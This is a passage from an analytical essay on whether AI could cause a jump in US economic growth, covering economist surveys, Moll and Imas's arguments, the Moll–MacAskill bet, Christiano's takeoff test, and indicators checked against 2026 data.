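Disagreement about the probabilities of the AI scenarios adds to the variance in proportion to the square of the growth difference between them. If the economists all expected 15 per cent growth in the rapid scenario, that difference would be 13 times as large, and the disagreement would add about 170 times as much variance. With everything else unchanged, it would then add roughly three times as much as disagreement about growth within a scenario.

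Cunningham could therefore be right about one group of people, and Karger and colleagues about another. If people think capable AI would transform the economy, their growth forecast depends mainly on whether they expect it to arrive, but if they expect a modest effect, its arrival doesn't change their forecast much. The survey included few people with the most extreme expectations, and Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10 per cent in their pooled results.

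The 16.1 per cent also reflects more than disagreement about AI's economic effects. The middle half of the economists' forecasts ran from 1.5 to 2.2 per cent in the slow scenario, which suggests that they disagree about growth even when AI has little to do with it. The range in the rapid scenario was wider, at 2.9 to 4.5 per cent. Some of this range may come from economists picturing different AI, since one might imagine AI that barely fits the scenario and another might imagine AI far more capable than it requires. Karger and colleagues accept that this is possible but think it had little effect, because the written explanations described fairly similar AI.

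A better test would survey economists and AI company staff together and specify exactly which tasks AI can do, what it costs and how many robots exist. Cunningham would be right if their growth forecasts then converged, but if the forecasts stayed far apart, the dispute would be mostly about economics.

### The case against double-digit growth

Some economists accept the technologists' view of AI but not their view of growth. Moll and Imas (2026) say in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening. They still consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and call 4 to 5 per cent a more reasonable baseline. That baseline is higher than the surveyed economists' forecast for the rapid scenario.

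They are responding to much higher forecasts from people in the AI industry:

- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could push growth to something like 10 to 15 per cent a year.
- Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that growth could reach 30 per cent a year or more within the decade.
- Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to allow for the economy doubling in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100 per cent a year. Elon Musk endorsed the post.

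Musk's own forecast for 2027 is much lower. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4% in 2027* (2026) quotes his guess that AI will roughly double growth from about 2 per cent, or perhaps more than double it. Growth of 4 per cent wouldn't settle the argument, because it would fit both Moll and Imas's baseline and Musk's forecast.

Moll and Imas recommend considering how large the economy will become before choosing a growth rate. Doubling in 15 years takes growth of 4.7 per cent a year, and growing tenfold in the same period takes 16.6 per cent. If growth stays at 2 per cent for the first five years, doubling within the 15 years takes 6.1 per cent a year for the remaining ten. Anyone who finds a doubling in 15 years surprisingly fast has reason to be cautious about predicting 15 per cent growth.

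They accept that a standard growth model can produce explosive growth with innocent-looking inputs. But they argue that it would take five things, all of which have to hold:

1. AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what AI produces, instead of shifting to personal services, scarce physical goods or other things with bottleneck tasks.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and companies invest enough to produce it.
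4. AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

If each of the five conditions had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones did, the chance of all five holding would be 33 per cent. At 60 per cent each, it would be 8 per cent. But a brief burst of rapid growth doesn't require the fifth condition, since growth reaches 15 per cent in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario with almost no research feedback.

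The third condition gets too little attention. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle objects that most studies estimate how much more people could produce with AI but don't address what the extra output would be for. If a company can write ten times as many reports but nobody wants to buy the extra ones, its contribution to GDP doesn't rise tenfold.

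### The replies

One reply is that automation doesn't have to reach the whole economy. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth in the GATE model may exceed 20 per cent when AI has automated only 30 per cent of tasks. However, the model also puts the optimal AI investment for 2025 at about $25 trillion, while five of the largest American technology companies together made about $448 billion in capital investments that year. Either investors are missing an extraordinary opportunity or GATE is too optimistic about how easily the economy can turn investment into output. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, doesn't personally predict average US growth of 30 per cent over the next ten years.

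Another reply is that AI is spreading faster than the historical comparisons suggest. In Epoch AI's *AI in 2040*, a conversation between two of its researchers, one says diffusion has been extraordinarily fast so far and the expected roadblocks haven't appeared. This is a good answer to anyone who expects adoption to take forty years, as it did for electric power. It is a weaker answer to Moll and Imas, because their other conditions could fail even if every company adopted AI immediately.

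The most serious reply is that the past may be a poor guide to AI's effects. Coey points out that economists base some models on the last 40 years and assume research will keep working the same way. If AI changes how quickly people find new ideas, those models won't capture the change. In *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, Cole (2026) reports Korinek's warning that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years.

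Moll and Imas's case is strongest for the next decade, because adoption, construction and investment all take time. It doesn't rule out a later jump in growth, and they don't claim it does. Their view is compatible with Erdil and Besiroglu's (2023) estimate of about even odds of explosive growth this century if AI can broadly replace workers.

### The bet

In August 2026 Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho bet against William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen on whether growth would jump. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. MacAskill's side wins if real US GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 per cent above its previous peak, which must be at least a year old. Otherwise, Moll's side wins.

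The peak rule excludes recoveries from recessions. If output per person fell by 10 per cent and then rose by 16 per cent, it would be only about 4 per cent above its old peak. The bettors also agreed to count only humans in the population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems.

MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll's side. At those odds, the bet is fair if the chance of a jump is 20 per cent, so MacAskill's side presumably thinks the chance is higher and Moll's side thinks it is lower. The 20 per cent figure comes from odds that five people accepted, not from a large market. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) calls the bet a genuine disagreement and sides with Moll.

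Moll could win the bet even if growth were unusually high. MacAskill would lose if growth reached 12 per cent a year, although that would be a jump by almost any definition and more than Moll and Imas expect. A bet with several thresholds, such as 5, 10 and 15 per cent, would show more about who was right.

### Different starting beliefs

Economists and technologists have argued about this for years without getting much closer to agreement. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 forecasting tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts. Participants estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in a single year before 2100. The median was initially 5 per cent among superforecasters and 25 per cent among AI experts. After the groups shared their arguments and were offered rewards for predicting each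 other's answers, the superforecasters' median fell to 2.5 per cent and the experts' stayed at 25 per cent.

In a follow-up, 22 people who disagreed about AI each spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarise the other side's arguments to that side's satisfaction. Their forecasts didn't converge either.

The essay's author, who is sceptical of explosive growth, thinks the arguments on both sides are weak. Growth models produce an explosion under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others, so people fall back on beliefs formed over a lifetime, mostly from evidence unrelated to AI. An economist, for example, may have seen growth stay at 2 per cent through many exciting new technologies. In an earlier debate, Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Tamay Besiroglu instead cited the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and described acceleration on this scale as something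 of a historical norm.

Starting beliefs matter a great deal when the evidence is weak. Suppose a new finding is twice as likely if a jump is coming as if it isn't. Someone who started at 2.5 per cent should move to about 5 per cent, and someone who started at 25 per cent should move to 40. Moving the first person from 2.5 to 25 per cent would take evidence 13 times as likely if a jump is coming as if it isn't. Several years of unusually fast growth, without a recession to explain them, might be evidence that strong, but repeating the same arguments almost certainly wouldn't be.

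## Checking the forecast against economic data

Moll and MacAskill may have to wait until the end of 2033 to settle their bet, but a forecaster can look for signs of a jump in growth much sooner. The signs should appear in a rough order, because people spend money on AI before it changes how much the economy produces. Investors build data centres, then customers pay for the models, then employers change whom they hire. GDP, the measure that matters most to a growth forecast, should be among the last to start growing much faster.

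### Christiano's 2018 test

In 2018, Christiano proposed what is now the usual test for a slow takeoff, which is that world output must double over four years before it first doubles within one. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) gives the full wording, which adds that an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. The four years must end before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise almost any takeoff would count as slow, because a four-year period containing a one-year doubling would normally show a doubling too.

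Here is the test applied to two invented series of growth rates.

| Year | Growth, series A | Output compared with four years earlier | Growth, series B | Output compared with four years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | | 3% | |
| 2 | 5% | | 3% | |
| 3 | 9% | | 3% | |
| 4 | 15% | 1.36 times | 4% | 1.14 times |
| 5 | 24% | 1.63 times | 6% | 1.17 times |
| 6 | 38% | 2.14 times | 15% | 1.31 times |
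| 7 | 60% | 3.15 times | 40% | 1.77 times |
| 8 | 105% | | 105% | |

Series A is a slow takeoff because output doubles over years 3 to 6, before it first doubles within a single year in year 8. Series B is a fast takeoff because output grows by only 77 per cent in the four years before it doubles within a single year.

Growth jumps in both series, so the test doesn't distinguish a jump from gradual change. An economy that keeps growing at 3 per cent a year takes 23 years to double, so the test never gives a result for it. The result can also come late, as in series A, where growth has tripled by year 3 but the test gives no result until the end of year 6.

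By this definition, a fast takeoff would have almost no precedent. AI Impacts looked for periods when world output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC, which excludes the industrial revolution. One coincides with the beginning of agriculture, though the records are sparse.

Christiano originally gave a fast takeoff a 30 per cent chance. In a reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, he raised this to 40–50 per cent, mostly for cases close to the boundary between slow and fast. He located the boundary with a simple model in which AI's output is added to what people produce and triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from producing as much as people to producing three times as much, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that year began, AI produced only 1/81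 as much as people, so the total rose from about 1 to 2 over those four years. The four-year doubling therefore ends just as the one-year doubling begins.

If AI's output grew fivefold a year instead, the takeoff would be fast. The one-year doubling would begin when AI produced a third as much as people, and total output would have grown by little more than a third over the previous four years. Christiano expected a slower takeoff than this model implies, partly because AI and people will need each other's work for a while.

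### Seven indicators

The table lists the indicators roughly in the order in which they should move.

| Indicator | Gradual path | Jump | How late the signal comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre investment | Levels off as a share of GDP | Keeps multiplying, paid for by earnings from finished centres | Early, but it reflects what investors expect |
| AI company revenue | Growth slows well before $1 trillion a year | Still about triples each year beyond $1 trillion | Within months |
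| Long-term interest rates, after inflation | Stay near their usual range | Rise by several points | Possibly years early, if investors see the jump coming |
| Employment in exposed jobs | Falls in some jobs while others take on the workers | Falls at all ages while employers keep output up | About a year |
| Labour's share of income | Drifts down by a point a year or less | Falls by several points a year | A year or two |
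| Productivity growth | Up to about 3.3% a year | Well above that for several years | Two or three years, or longer with a J-curve |
| GDP growth | Roughly 2–3.5% a year | Above 5%, then above 10% | Last |

Interest rates are one check on the forecast because they should rise if people expect to be much richer and so have less reason to save, and if companies expect rapid growth and so want to borrow and invest. In a common textbook formula, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) equals a constant for impatience plus expected consumption growth times a number often set near one. If that number is one and impatience adds 1 percentage point, expected growth of 2 per cent gives a real rate of 3 per cent, and expected growth of 10 per cent gives 11 per cent. Even a one-in-five chance of 10 per cent growth, with 2 per cent growth otherwise, would raise the rate from 3 to 4.6 per cent.

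Interest rates can stay low even when a jump in growth is coming, because investors may not believe in it until it has begun, and workers who fear losing their jobs to AI may save more, which pushes rates down. Heavy government borrowing can also push rates up for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Revenue and data centres in late 2026

Of the indicators, revenue looks most like the start of a jump. Todd reports revenue of $100 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026. That is more than three times what they and xAI were earning together at the end of 2025.

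AI revenue is still too small to affect growth much. If it tripled every year from July 2026, it would reach $300 billion in 2027, $900 billion in 2028 and $2.7 trillion in 2029. The last increase would equal more than 5 per cent of today's GDP, although some of the money would only replace other spending. A forecaster who expects a jump around 2030 should therefore expect revenue to keep growing at roughly this pace. Christiano thought a slow takeoff very likely if AI revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars before AI became transformative. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the result would depend heavily on how investors valued AI.

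Investment is growing quickly too. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that, in the government's first estimate for the third quarter, spending on computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 per cent and spending on software at 9.6 per cent. Home building shrank, partly because data centres competed with it for resources.

Building data centres raises GDP whether or not they ever help anyone produce more, so counting this construction as a productivity gain is a mistake. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported chips. Investment rises by $10 billion, but statisticians subtract the imports, so GDP rises by $4 billion. That $4 billion pays for domestic work such as pouring concrete and laying cables.

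The subtraction can also mislead in the other direction. In the Chinese news report *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎*, 牛 (2026) writes that trade took 3.21 percentage points off US growth in the third quarter. Much of this was imported AI equipment that had already been counted as investment, so subtracting it cancelled out part of the investment figure and didn't make the economy smaller.

### Growth and productivity in late 2026

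Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* that US GDP grew at an annualised rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter. "Annualised" means the economy would grow by 4.3 per cent if it kept up that pace for a year. It grew by about 1.1 per cent in the quarter.

Treating one such quarter as a trend is probably the easiest mistake to make with these data. Annualised growth in the last four quarters was 0.2, 2.5, 2.2 and 4.3 per cent, which compounds to 2.3 per cent over the year. That is between the usual medium-run baseline of government and private forecasters, which Karger and colleagues put at 2.0 per cent, and the roughly 2.5 per cent that the groups they surveyed expected.

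Quarterly rates also change as better data arrive. The third-quarter figure was 3.4 per cent a month earlier. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP Price Index* (2026) shows that the estimate for the last quarter of 2025 fell from 1.4 per cent to 0.5, and the estimate for the second quarter of 2026 rose from 1.5 to 2.2. Estimates at the time put growth in the third quarter of 2025 at 4.4 per cent, but this was not the start of a jump, because growth slowed in the next quarter.

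Productivity growth is respectable but not unusual. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier. Its *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December, raised the figure to 2.4 per cent. Productivity has grown by 2.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019, much faster than the 1.5 per cent of the previous business cycle but almost the same as the average of 2.2 per cent since 1947.

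In the same release, output per hour at nonfinancial corporations rose more dramatically, by 5.0 per cent over the year, well above the average for the internet-era surge. Growth at that rate across the whole economy for several years would be strong evidence that something had changed, but this figure covers only one year and part of the economy. Some of the rise may also disappear in revisions, because statisticians calculate this sector's output from incomes, including profits, which rose a lot. Productivity in manufacturing fell slightly.

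### Labour's share and interest rates

Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Gross domestic income is the total that people and companies earn from production, and in theory it equals GDP. The share is likely to be below half for 2026 as a whole, which would be the first such year since records began in 1929. Pay hasn't necessarily fallen, because the share also drops when profits grow faster than pay.

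A jump in growth driven by AI that replaces workers would lower labour's share of income, but that share began falling long before today's AI. In EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr says the decline began in 2001. Barr uses a different measure of the share, which was 60 to 65 per cent after the Second World War and 52.8 per cent in mid-2026.

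The speed of the decline is more informative. Labour's share fell from 53.0 per cent in 2021 to 50.9 per cent in 2025, or about half a point a year, according to annual figures in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income*. The latest quarter is 1.3 points below the 2025 average, so the decline may have sped up. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, labour's share falls by about four points a year.

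Interest rates do not clearly support or contradict the forecast. The higher borrowing costs that Brown mentions may reflect inflation, because prices rose by 3.8 per cent in the year to October and lenders want higher rates when inflation is high. Yields on inflation-protected government bonds are a better guide because they separate real interest rates from inflation.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

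The best-known evidence that AI is already affecting employment comes from the payroll company ADP, whose records cover millions of American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used these records to compare jobs in which AI can do much of the work, such as programming and customer service, with jobs less exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the exposed jobs had fallen by 16 per cent relative to the others, after controlling for changes at each company. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The declines were concentrated in jobs where AI replaces work instead of assisting with it.

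The researchers updated the study in August 2026. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Smith, 2026) puts the gap at 19 per cent. *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese article on the update, gives 15 per cent for July 2025 on the same measure and attributes most of the change to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. The article also lists reasons for caution: the gap shrinks when the researchers allow for education, some of it appeared before generative AI was widely used, and it is larger in ADP's records than in some national surveys.

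Other studies find less evidence that AI has reduced early-career employment. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a national household survey and found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026, whether compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one didn't change the result. Karger and colleagues cite a Danish study that found a similar decline in early-career jobs, but no link between the decline and companies' adoption of AI.

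These findings can all be true. A graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a shop instead adds to the gap in the payroll data but isn't unemployed. Companies may also be hiring fewer juniors because they expect AI to improve, or for other reasons, such as higher interest rates. The payroll study is moderate evidence that AI is changing who gets hired, but only weak evidence for a jump in growth, because it concerns a small group of workers and doesn't show that their employers are producing more.

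### Why a quiet economy proves little

Apart from revenue and investment, these readings mostly fit a gradual path. That is weak evidence against a later jump, because the Anthropic Institute's three scenarios differ little through 2027.

Years of ordinary growth become more informative as the expected date of a jump gets closer. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that growth will jump by 2033. They give growth a 60 per cent chance of staying ordinary through 2028 if a jump is coming, and a 90 per cent chance if not. If growth does stay ordinary through 2028, their estimate should fall to 18 per cent. Suppose they also give growth only a 30 per cent chance of staying ordinary through 2030 if a jump is coming, and still a 90 per cent chance if not. If growth stays ordinary through 2030, their estimate should fall to 10 per cent.

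The thresholds below are judgements based on the growth rates and scenarios discussed so far. They don't apply during a rebound from a recession, which can raise GDP and productivity growth for a year or two. The earlier readings deserve less weight because many things other than AI could produce them.

| Date | Reading | Raises belief in a jump | Lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | Output per hour, last quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier | Up 3.5% or more | Up less than 1.5% |
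| July 2027 | Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $300 billion or more | Less than $150 billion |
| End of 2027 | Employment in exposed jobs | Falls among experienced workers too, while their employers' output grows | The gap for young workers closes although companies use more AI |
| End of 2027 | Long-term real interest rates | Up two points or more, without a surge in government borrowing | Little changed (weak evidence) |
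| Early 2029 | Employee pay as a share of gross domestic income in 2028 | Below 46% | 49% or more |
| Early 2029 | Average productivity growth in 2027 and 2028 | Well above 3.3% | Below 2% |
| Early 2030 | GDP growth in 2029 | Above 5% | Below 3% |
| Early 2031 | GDP growth in 2030 | Above 10% | Below 3.5% |
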